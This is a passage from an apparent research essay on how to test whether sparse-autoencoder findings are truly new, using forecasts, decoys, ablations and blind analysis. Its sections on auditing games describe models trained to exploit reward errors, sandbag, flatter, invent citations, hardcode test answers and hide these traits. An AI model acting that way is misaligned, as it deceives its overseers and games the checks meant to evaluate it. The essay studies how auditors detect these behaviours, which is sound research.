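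DellaVigna and colleagues also expect that forecasts could make null results easier to publish and help teams choose what to test. A team with a null result could compare it with what experts predicted instead of with zero. If editors gave an 80% chance that questions in headlines attract clicks, a good study that found no effect would be surprising. A team with a dozen ideas and enough participants to test three could drop the ideas that its best forecasters think will fail.

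Forecasts are worth comparing with results only if the forecasters know something about the subject. In an earlier experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, 208 academic experts predicted how 15 treatments, such as different payments, would affect people's effort on a task. The average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual ones. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank did no better.

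In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) later analysed all 100 projects posted on the platform between 2020 and 2024, with 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 projects. The average forecast was again a good guide to the results, although forecasters tended to overestimate effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

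A team should average many forecasts and be wary of giving more weight to famous or confident people. We don't yet know whether this carries over from social science to SAE features. Behavioural economists predicting the effect of a bonus have seen many similar experiments, while few people have experience of which headline features predict clicks.

### Name it first, then rate it

For the imagined headline study, which puts forward five concepts, the forecasting step could work like this:

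1. The team recruits 90 people who work with headlines, including editors and data scientists. It assigns 45 at random to forecast and keeps 45 for later.
2. Before seeing any list, each forecaster names up to ten concepts that they think raise or lower click rates, with the direction.
3. Each forecaster then sees 25 concepts in random order. Five are the team's candidates, 15 are decoys from the same dictionary and five are links that other researchers have already published.
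4. For each concept, they divide 100% between three outcomes of the registered test: more clicks, fewer clicks, or no confirmed link.
5. They also report whether they have heard anything about the study. The team analyses those who have separately.
6. The custodian locks the answers, and only then releases the click figures.
7. The other 45 people learn the results and say what they would have predicted without them.

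The order of the second and third steps matters because recognising an idea is much easier than producing it. To name a concept, an expert has to search through everything that might affect clicks, and this search is what the SAE is supposed to contribute. Once the expert is given a list to rate, the search has already been done and they only have to judge each item.

The two answers could differ widely for the first section's finding about archaic spellings. Perhaps no expert would name it unaided, but many would give it an 80% chance if they saw it on a list. The unaided answers matter more for judging counterfactual credit, and the ratings matter more for judging whether the result was unexpected.

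Some experts may have had an idea that appears in none of the free lists. If none of the 45 forecasters names a concept, as many as 6% of similar experts could still name it, or about 30 people in a profession of 500. The team also needs coders to decide whether "teasing the reader" counts as naming "headlines phrased as questions". The coders should match the free lists against all 25 concepts without knowing which are the candidates.

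### Choosing the decoys

The survey on emergent misalignment used results the researchers made up. In a famous example from sociology, Paul Lazarsfeld used the same idea in 1949. He listed several findings about American soldiers, with a plausible reason for each, and then told readers that the studies had found the opposite every time. Behavioral Scientist describes the prediction platform as a scientific answer to the bias that Lazarsfeld fought with rhetoric. *How scientists fool themselves* mentions researchers who work with "strategically faked data" to keep their expectations out of an analysis.

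With an SAE, the registered team can use randomly drawn features as decoys instead of inventing them. It has already labelled 40 such features, so it can put 15 of them on the list after removing any that overlap with the candidates. Unlike invented decoys, these don't depend on someone's idea of what sounds plausible, and they went through the same labelling procedure as the real candidates. The team should still check that the wording doesn't reveal which items are decoys. If the candidates have polished definitions and the decoys have three-word labels, forecasters will be able to tell them apart.

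A decoy here is an unselected concept, and it may have a real link with clicks. The custodian can run the registered test on the decoys too and report those results separately. Since the team makes no discovery claim about the decoys, the cutoff for the five candidates can stay at 0.01.

The published links test whether the forecasters know the field. One could be the link between negative wording and engagement that Robertson and colleagues reported in 2023. If the forecasters rate the published links no higher than the decoys, their surprise at the new candidates is weak evidence of what specialists know.

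### Turning forecasts into a score

A standard measure of surprise is

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

where p is the probability that the forecasters gave to what actually happened. The unit is the bit. An outcome with a 50% forecast scores 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. A forecast of 4% gives about 4.6 bits, and one of 90% gives 0.15.

The team can use the same formula to pay the forecasters, deducting the same amount for each bit of surprise. Forecasters who want to earn the most on average then do best by stating what they really believe. Someone who gives 0% to an outcome that then happens would get an infinite score, so the team should set a minimum probability of 1%.

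The surprise score depends on how the team averages the experts' forecasts. If one expert gives a link 50% and another gives it 2%, their average probability is 26%, which is 1.9 bits, but averaging their separate scores gives 3.3 bits. The first figure measures how surprised the group should be if it pools its knowledge, and it is the better choice because average forecasts have done well. The second measures how surprised a typical member was. A team that wants an impressive number will be tempted to use the second, so the registration should specify which one it will report.

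A high score can also mean only that forecasters are cautious. Most features have no detectable link with clicks, so sensible people will give a low probability to any particular link. The decoys in the table show how low this probability is, with forecasters giving each direction an average of 8%.

| Confirmed link (invented) | Forecast | Surprise | Surprise above decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrased as a question, more clicks | 60% | 0.7 bits | −2.9 bits |
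| Mentions a lake or river, more clicks | 8% | 3.6 bits | 0 bits |
| Promises a discount, fewer clicks | 2% | 5.6 bits | 2.0 bits |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the decoys' forecast to the candidate's. Forecasters largely knew about questions. They had no idea about lakes and rivers, which they rated like any random feature, and they held a wrong belief about discounts. A paper could call both the lakes-and-rivers and discount findings unexpected, but only the discount finding contradicts what people believed. I would guess that ignorance is more common than wrong belief for SAE findings, since most features are too specific for anyone to have a view on.

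Comparing the forecasters with the people who learn the results first measures hindsight bias in this study. If the second group say they would have given the discount link 12%, their surprise is 3.1 bits, a little over half the forecasters' surprise. An editor can then estimate how obvious the result will seem to readers who already know it, without borrowing a correction from Fischhoff's experiments. With 45 people in each group, the comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations for a single concept. For the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, each group would need about 100 people.

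### Testing what grandmasters know

Forecasts depend on what people can put into words. A chess player may use an idea for years without having a name for it, so a free list would understate what the player knows. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) measured knowledge by performance instead. The paper studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

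"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" searched AlphaZero's activations, without using an SAE, for directions that separated the lines of play the program preferred from weaker alternatives. It then filtered the resulting concepts in two ways. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero improved at choosing the right moves after training on examples of it. It also had to be novel, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did.

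Four top grandmasters then took part in a test with three stages:

1. They solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, without any help.
2. They saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four players did better in the third stage than in the first. The first stage measures prior knowledge, because players who already had the concept would tend to find the move even if they couldn't explain it. Hindsight can't affect their answers at that stage because they haven't seen the solution.

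The improvement is harder to interpret. The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied solutions to unrelated puzzles. Some of the gain could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from the new puzzles being easier. A wrong answer in the first stage is also ambiguous, because a player can know an idea and still miscalculate. The study is good evidence that grandmasters could learn from these positions, but weaker evidence that each concept was new to them.

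In a similar test for headlines, editors would see two versions of the same headline, one with the concept and one without, and predict which will get more clicks. We would measure how often they choose the version with the concept, which should be about half the time if they have no view. Counting how often they are right on real pairs of headlines would work much less well. If a concept shifts clicks by a fifth of a standard deviation, someone who knew only that would pick the winner just 56% of the time, and it would take more than 600 pairs to distinguish this from guessing.

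### Language models as forecasters

A laboratory can avoid hindsight bias by asking an older model to predict a result that became public after the model's training data ended. Experts who have learned the result can't return to their earlier state of mind. The model can also answer thousands of questions for little money.

Language models could already predict some research results well in 2024, and today's models are considerably stronger. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), models and human experts saw two versions of a study's abstract, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, and the experts 63%. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 predicted the effects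 in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions correlated 0.85 with the actual effects. The correlation was no lower for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory alone can't explain it.

The main danger is leakage, and choosing a model whose training data ended before the publication date doesn't reliably prevent it. The preprint on emergent misalignment came out in February 2025, long before the *Nature* article. A model with training data up to the end of 2025 would predate the article but could still have been trained on the preprint, the arguments about it and several follow-up papers. A team should therefore choose a model whose training data ended before any trace of the result became public, and switch off its web access.

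Asking a model whether it remembers a paper isn't enough to establish that it doesn't already know the result. In the discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, participants noted that most of the safety papers in the test predated most of the models' knowledge cut-offs. One participant was fairly confident that the models hadn't memorised any of the papers, and worried more about poor prompting and the small number of papers. That may be right, but a model that can't recall a paper may still have absorbed its conclusion from later work that assumes it.

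Even a modest leak of test results can greatly inflate a model's accuracy. If a model has seen 30% of the results in a test and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the others, its overall accuracy is about 71%, compared with 60% on the results it hasn't seen. A better check is to compare its accuracy on results from just before and just after its training data ended. A sharp drop suggests that the model was remembering the earlier results.

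A model can also do the free-listing task far more times than a panel of editors could. The team can ask it 1,000 times for ten concepts that might affect clicks, and count how many lists contain each candidate. If "phrased as a question" appears in 700 of them, anyone with access to the model could have had the hypothesis for a few dollars, and the SAE deserves little credit for suggesting it. If a concept never appears, the model is unlikely to suggest it on its own, but this doesn't show that editors lack the idea, because much of what they know may never have reached the model's training text.

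### Searching for surprise

Once a model can score surprise, it can also search for it. This calls for a measure of how much a result changes someone's beliefs, known as Bayesian surprise:

$$D = \sum_h P(h \mid \text{data}) \, \log_2 \frac{P(h \mid \text{data})}{P(h)}$$

Here h runs over the possible answers, such as "the link exists" and "it doesn't", P(h) is the belief before seeing the data, and P(h | data) is the belief afterwards. If the data raise the probability of a link from 4% to 90%, D is 3.7 bits. If weak data raise it only from 4% to 10%, D is 0.05 bits. The simpler score, −log₂ p, is high for any improbable outcome, including random noise from which nobody learns anything.

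Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*, used surprise to guide a search for discoveries. A language model proposed hypotheses about a dataset and stated its belief in each before and after running an analysis. A tree search then spent more effort on lines of inquiry that had shifted the model's beliefs. Across 21 datasets, this produced 5% to 29% more findings that surprised the model than other search methods did. Human experts also found about two-thirds of the findings surprising.

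A team could rank SAE features in the same way, and the list would probably be more interesting than one ranked by correlation alone. It would also contain more mistakes, because the search selects for whatever changes the model's beliefs. A bug in the analysis can change them a lot if the model misses it, and so can results on subjects the model was misinformed about. Findings from such a search need testing on held-out data at least as much as any others. They also need human forecasts, to check that the results surprise people as well as the model.

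### Surprising results are more often wrong

The main objection to rewarding surprise at all is that a result that surprises experts may mean something went wrong with the study. Eva Vivalt, one of the economists behind the platform, accepts this in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*. But she adds that if the study was well designed and others have replicated it, the result may instead change how people understand the subject.

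The arithmetic supports the worry. Take a test that 80% of real links and 1% of false ones pass. If experts gave a link an even chance beforehand and their forecasts are well calibrated, it is 99% likely to be real once it passes. If they gave it 4%, it is only 77% likely to be real:

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.01} \approx 77\%$$

Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the probability that the surprising link is true to 99.6%. If the cutoff let through 5% of false links, the probability after passing the first test would be 40%.

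The weight given to experts' doubts should depend on how good their forecasts are. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found that forecasts predicted, though far from perfectly, which classic psychology findings would replicate. Running the replications was much more informative. A low forecast is therefore a reason to test a finding again, but if the finding keeps passing, the forecast is a poor reason to reject it.

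Research on emergent misalignment has produced both a surprise that held up and one that mostly didn't. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* and other follow-up work reproduced the main effect in many models and with other kinds of training data, such as bad medical advice. *An Emergent Mirage* also reproduced it, and at first found that a small number of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. Most of that second effect was an artefact of differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A forecasting survey might well have given this rapid realignment a high surprise score, even though it was mostly a quirk of the data.

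The poem result, that the model plans its rhymes, is also well confirmed. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one ending in "green". *What's the plan?* then showed that much simpler techniques could steer the rhymes of many other models. But the evidence that the planning surprised specialists is still one team's recollection.

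A team claiming a discovery should publish the forecasts with the results but not call the link surprising until it has passed a test on new data. The more bits of surprise a finding has, the stricter that test should be. In the headline study, the discount link had a forecast of 2%, so passing the registered test would leave it only about 62% likely to be real. It would still need testing on a second set of headlines, preferably from another news site, before anyone rewrote their headlines because of it.

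## Running the search with and without the dictionary

Even a finding that surprised every forecaster might have turned up without an SAE. The most direct way to check is to run the search with and without the SAE's dictionary. An organiser gives several teams the same data, time and money, lets half of them use the dictionary, and compares their findings with those of the other half, the comparison arm. In a smaller version, called an ablation, researchers replace the dictionary with something simpler and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

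*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published example of such a trial for discovery claims. It compares its own SAE method with three other methods and includes ablations.

### Forty-five hypotheses out of sixty

HypotheSAEs is their name for the search method described in the first section. They ran it on three real datasets:

- Pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested for the same article. The outcome was which one drew more clicks.
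- Restaurant reviews from Yelp, with star ratings as the outcome.
- Speeches in the US Congress from 2005 to 2007, with the speaker's party as the outcome.

The competing methods were BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC. BERTopic sorts texts into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini then marked which held-out texts contained each concept, and one regression used all 20 concepts to predict the outcome. A hypothesis counted if its p-value was below 0.0025, the Bonferroni cutoff for 20 tests. Because all 20 concepts are in the same regression, a method gains little by proposing the same idea twice.

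| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The SAE's hypotheses also predicted the outcome better in eight of nine comparisons. HypoGeniC did slightly better on Yelp, with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating.

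The methods ran under somewhat different conditions. Movva and colleagues let the competing methods use up to 50 times as much money and time as the SAE. But they gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training texts, because those methods run a language model on every text, while the SAE learned from 200,000 reviews and 114,000 speech excerpts. HypoGeniC proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4o used elsewhere. NLParam and HypoGeniC also ran mostly on default settings, whereas the researchers tuned the SAE's size and sparsity for each dataset. The cap on training texts can't explain the result on headlines, where the SAE's lead was largest, because that dataset was small enough to fit under the cap.

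The ablations are a cleaner test than the comparison with rival methods, because only the source of the features changed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that 30 of 60 hypotheses were significant when features were chosen directly from the text embeddings, 27 when they came from a small network trained to predict the outcome, and 23 when they were principal components. With the SAE, 45 were significant, which is 15 more than the best ablation and 21 to 25 more than the rival methods. The difference between 45 and 30 would have a p-value of about 0.008 if the 60 hypotheses were independent, but they come from only three datasets.

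The SAE's main advantage was that its features were easier to describe. Its labels scored 0.84 for agreement with their features, compared with 0.64 for the best ablation. The hypotheses' average predictive performance hardly differed (0.717 against 0.706).

### Which findings did the arms share?

Counterfactual credit depends on whether the comparison arm found the *same* things, which these totals don't measure. Movva and colleagues list every significant headline hypothesis, so a reader can compare the methods' lists. Matched loosely, six of the SAE's 15 hypotheses have a counterpart on a rival method's list: two about surprise, two about the gender of the person in the story, one about video and one about questions. The other nine, including those about photographs, embarrassment and environmental issues, don't. The rival methods also found about four relationships that aren't on the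 SAE's list, such as fewer clicks for puns.

Without using an SAE, NLParam found the link between surprise and clicks that Peng and colleagues give as an example of an unknown. Three of the four methods found that Upworthy headlines phrased as questions got fewer clicks, the reverse of the result in the imagined headline study.

This matching is only a rough guide. Anyone who knows which arm produced a hypothesis can be generous or strict about what counts as a match, so people who don't know should do the matching. One list per method is also too few to estimate a probability. It would be better to have several teams in each arm and to repeat the SAE search with new seeds, because many features depend on the seed. If seven of ten teams with the dictionary find a link and two of ten without it do, the dictionary's estimated credit for that link is 50 percentage points, but even a gap that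 large has a p-value of 0.07 with this many teams.

The organiser should also start from the pooled findings of both arms. If a team first announces an SAE finding and then asks a comparison arm to look for it, the SAE's success rate is 100% by construction, while the comparison arm has only one attempt to find it.

### How Movva and colleagues judged usefulness and novelty

Three computational social scientists who were not authors judged whether each significant hypothesis from the headline and Congress data was helpful and whether it was clear. They saw the hypotheses in random order. By majority vote, 24 of the SAE's 30 hypotheses were helpful, 29 were clear, and 23 were both. BERTopic, the runner-up, had seven that were both.

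Most of that lead comes from the SAE having a larger number of significant hypotheses to rate. BERTopic had only 11, so its share was 64%, compared with 77% for the SAE, and that difference could easily be chance. Producing more good hypotheses is an advantage, but the ratings don't show that a typical SAE hypothesis is much better than a typical BERTopic one.

Movva and colleagues tested novelty, which the raters did not judge, with regressions like the residual test that Ludwig and Mullainathan used on judges' decisions. For Congress, they generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. They then added counts of 300 phrases that earlier researchers had linked to one party or the other, and 28 of the 33 still helped to predict the party. For headlines, all 15 of their hypotheses stayed significant after they controlled for five from an earlier study of the same data.

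These checks show that the hypotheses add predictive information to two earlier studies, but not that the links would be new to a specialist. For example, one of the strongest Congress results is that Republicans more often said "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural request. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party manages much of the business on the floor. BERTopic found the same pattern. A phrase count is also a noisy measure of a concept, so a better measure of the same concept can stay predictive after controlling for the count. The earlier list already had "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase. The SAE's version, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", is more informative, but it refines a known link.

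The same five people wrote this study and the position paper that uses it as leading evidence for SAEs, so comparisons by other groups are especially valuable. Xu and colleagues, who built on the method, had two specialists per dataset rate only the hypotheses that one version found and the other missed. This is a good way to avoid crediting both versions for shared findings. But both versions used an SAE, and each average covered only five hypotheses.

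### Auditing games

In an auditing game, organisers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask auditors to find it. Since the organisers know what the flaw is, they can score the auditors without arguing about whether the finding is true.

Anthropic ran a blind audit in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams looked for this hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed.

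The game showed that people can find a hidden objective, but not how much the SAE helped, because the successful teams also had weights and data that the fourth team lacked. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the only team to fail would be the restricted one. Semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, also did well here, and Marks, the study's lead author, concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought.

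*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with models that deliberately hid their abilities. The auditors skipped SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. Training time can therefore rule out SAEs on a tight schedule, but the game didn't test how well they would work if supplied ready-made. After the game, the researchers examined the models' most active features and found some that an auditor might have considered suspicious. They remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, so hindsight may have affected their views.

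### AuditBench: 56 models and one patient auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. These combinations made 56 models.

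The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each condition it got one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Auditor's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
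| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. SAEs helped little on any type of model. A fair summary is that this SAE tool added little to ordinary conversation when this auditor used it.

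The tool used a public SAE for Llama and showed the auditor features active on 50 general prompts, so a feature for a rare trigger might never have appeared. The auditor also missed useful evidence when testing a model that cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might have investigated those features.

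The SAE seemed to make a large difference for one model, which had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs without an extra tool and in eight of 16 with the SAE. Features about AI governance had led the auditor to ask about policy. Taken alone, the difference has a p-value of about 0.015, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from 56 models because it was striking. It is also one of the 12 models on which they had developed and tuned the tools. With each of three other tools, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, so it did not need the SAE to find it.

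### What planted answers leave out

With planted answers, a team can count the links it missed, which is impossible in a search of real data because nobody knows how many links exist. If some of the datasets contain no link, the team can also measure how often a method reports a false one.

The results depend heavily on how the organisers planted the behaviours. In AuditBench, text completion found 87% of the behaviours taught through documents when the models had only the milder training against confessing. Text completion is close to how those models learned the behaviours. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, nine of 12 tools did worse than no tool, and none improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that developed a flaw by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues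 warn that narrow finetuning may leave unusually clear traces, which would make every planted flaw easier to find than a natural one.

Planted links in text have a similar problem. Xu and colleagues built collections of bills with known differences in topic and compared SAE methods with asking a language model directly. They also included a control that labelled 20 texts split into two arbitrary groups, which shows how well a method can score by naming common topics. When the relevant topics were fairly rare, the control scored 0.40 out of 1 for matching the planted answers, and the ordinary SAE method scored 0.38. Without the control, 0.38 would have looked like a modest success. The SAE method had no information about which topics counted, so this result doesn't show that SAEs work poorly.

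The larger gap is that a planted concept is never new, because whoever plants it can already name it. Recovering every planted flaw shows only that a tool can search well among ideas people already have. If an auditor discovers a real flaw that the organisers didn't plant, the scoring counts it as a wrong guess. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with quirks their base model already had. Organisers should therefore keep the "wrong" answers and test them, since any real discoveries will be among them.

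### How many searches are enough?

Suppose 20 teams search with the dictionary and 20 without it, each on a different problem. Twelve of the first group and eight of the second find a real link that nobody had reported. The success rates are 60% and 40%, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.34. This means that if the dictionary made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 34% of the time.

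To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level with 80% power, each arm needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

cases. For 60% and 40%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 per arm. Fisher's test is somewhat strict and needs about a dozen more. With only 20 per arm, the trial would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference, so a null result from such a trial shouldn't count against SAEs either.

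Organisers can use fewer problems if they give each one to two teams, one with the dictionary and one without, because some problems are easy or hopeless for everyone. Suppose both teams succeed on 35% of problems and both fail on 35%. Only the team with the dictionary succeeds on another 25%, and only the team without it succeeds on the remaining 5%. The success rates are still 60% and 40%, but about 57 shared problems are now enough.

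Repeating a search on the same problem helps much less than searching a new one. AuditBench ran 896 audits per tool, 16 on each of 56 models. If results on the same model correlate at 0.5, those 896 audits provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. They provide even less if results also correlate across models with the same behaviour.

### Leaks, skill and weak rivals

A large trial can still produce the wrong result if ideas leak between arms. An analyst who has read the SAE's labels can't forget them when a colleague in the comparison arm asks for advice. Suppose a quarter of the teams without the dictionary learn enough this way to do as well as those with it. The comparison arm's success rate then rises from 40% to 45%, and the trial needs about 170 cases per arm instead of 95.

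Language models can leak results from their training data here, as they can in forecasting. The headline results have been public since 2025, so a newer model in the comparison arm may repeat the SAE's findings unless the trial uses data collected after the model's training ended.

Skill can differ between arms by chance, especially when there are few teams. Assigning teams at random helps, and it works better if the organiser first pairs teams of similar experience and then randomly splits each pair between the arms. Alternatively, every team can do some problems with the dictionary and some without, in random order. The problems have to come from different fields, or a team will carry over what it learned. Agents make this much easier, because the same model can start every search with no memory of the others. Sheshadri and colleagues note that human auditors can't repeat a game once they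 know the answer.

The comparison arm also needs methods strong enough that it could win. In a discussion of SAE results used in the first section, one participant advised trying strong baselines on every new project and getting excited only when interpretability helps with problems that seem hard to solve without it. For headlines, the comparison teams should have a current language model, topic models and the same labelling procedure. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice in early 2025, but models have improved so much since then that a new trial could give a different result.

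Budgets should be equal too, and the organiser has to decide whether training the dictionary counts. The training time should come out of the team's budget if it has to train its own dictionary, but not if a suitable one is already public. The comparison measures something different under each rule, so a report should state which rule the organiser used.

### Hiding the answers, as physicists do

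Physicists have long worried that analysts stop looking for mistakes once a result matches what they expect. In a blind analysis, they make every decision about the analysis before they can see the result. Fermilab's experiment on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, measured a frequency with a clock whose exact rate was known only to the two people outside the collaboration who had set it. The team could check its data and compare separate analyses, but it couldn't calculate the final answer until it agreed to reveal the rate in 2021.

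A custodian can do something similar for headlines by secretly tossing a coin to decide whether to reverse the click figures, which would make the most popular headlines appear the least popular. The team can still find features that predict clicks and decide what to exclude, but it doesn't know whether a concept raises or lowers clicks, so it is harder to invent a theory to fit the direction. The team can work out whether the figures were reversed if it recognises a link it already knows, such as the one for negative words. The custodian can reduce this risk by first removing the effects of known links from the click figures.

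Gravitational-wave physicists went further and tested their whole organisation. In September 2010, a few people secretly added a false signal to the data from the LIGO and Virgo detectors. The rest of the collaboration knew this could happen, but not whether or when it had. They found the signal, spent months checking it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before learning in March 2011 that it was a test. Analysts had also noticed a false signal injected in 2007, but were not confident enough to claim a detection.

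For an SAE trial, the custodian could pick a concept, such as lakes, and create a false link by raising the click figures of headlines that mention it. The false link should be in both the exploration data and the held-out data, so that it passes through every stage as a real one would. All teams have to know that some links may be false, and nobody may publish until the custodian reveals which ones are. People who haven't seen the dictionary should choose the concepts, because if the custodian picks labels from the SAE, every false link will be one that the SAE can represent.

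Judges also shouldn't know which arm produced each finding. An outsider should collect the findings from both arms, merge duplicates, rewrite everything in the same style and add decoys. Shuffling alone, as Movva and colleagues did, can leave clues in the wording. One of HypoGeniC's hypotheses was that a headline "poses a rhetorical question that may disengage the reader", and a judge who has seen a few like that could learn to recognise the method. To check whether the judges can tell the arms apart, the organiser can ask them to guess which arm produced each finding. With 60 findings, half from each arm, a judge who is only guessing will get 40 or more right less than 1% of the time.

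The judges should assume each link is real and rate its usefulness before seeing the test results. If they know which links failed, they will probably find those less interesting.

### The full sequence

The table puts the steps in order and gives the closest example of each.

| Step | Closest example |
|---|---|
| 1. Register the rules, the budgets, the number of findings per team and what counts as new. | Betley and colleagues preregistered 48 test questions, though not a search through features. |
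| 2. A custodian holds back the test data and plants a few false links. | The LIGO and Virgo injections |
| 3. Assign teams at random to search with or without the dictionary. | Sheshadri and colleagues gave one agent different tools, which removes differences in skill. |
| 4. Log every feature and hypothesis that anyone inspects. | Enkhbayar reported most of the counts. |
| 5. Each team submits its findings, with definitions and predicted directions. | Goodfire chose its 11 predictors before testing them on a second cohort. |
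| 6. An outsider pools the findings, adds decoys and hides their origin. | Movva and colleagues shuffled hypotheses from four methods. |
| 7. Specialists name likely findings and then forecast the results, while others search the record. | Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers with a mix of real and invented results. |
| 8. Judges rate usefulness and guess each finding's origin. | Three outside raters judged the hypotheses of Movva and colleagues, but only those that had passed the test. |
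| 9. The custodian runs each test once on the held-out data. | Movva and colleagues tested all 60 hypotheses from each method on held-out texts. |
| 10. The custodian reveals the planted links, the decoys and the arms. | The LIGO and Virgo injections |
| 11. Publish all the counts, including failed tests, findings that were already known and teams that found nothing. | Sheshadri and colleagues published results for every tool, including those that made the auditor worse. |

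No study appears to have run the whole procedure. Among searches for unknown links, HypotheSAEs comes closest, with comparisons to rival methods, ablations, held-out tests and outside raters. But Movva and colleagues report no registered rules, decoys or forecasts, and they checked novelty only against earlier studies. AuditBench has a far larger trial, but its organisers already knew the answers.

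If 190 human teams each spent 40 hours on a search, the searches alone would take about four person-years. Software could do them cheaply. One HypotheSAEs run on the Congress data took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, so 190 similar runs would cost about $245. It would be harder to find 95 datasets different enough to count as separate cases, and specialists in each field to judge the results.

A team with one dataset and a finding to announce can still run the ablation. The team repeats the search with principal components or the raw embeddings in place of the SAE, keeps the labelling and tests the same, and gives both lists of findings to someone who doesn't know which method produced which list. If the finding is on both lists, the team can announce it but shouldn't say that the SAE was needed to find it.
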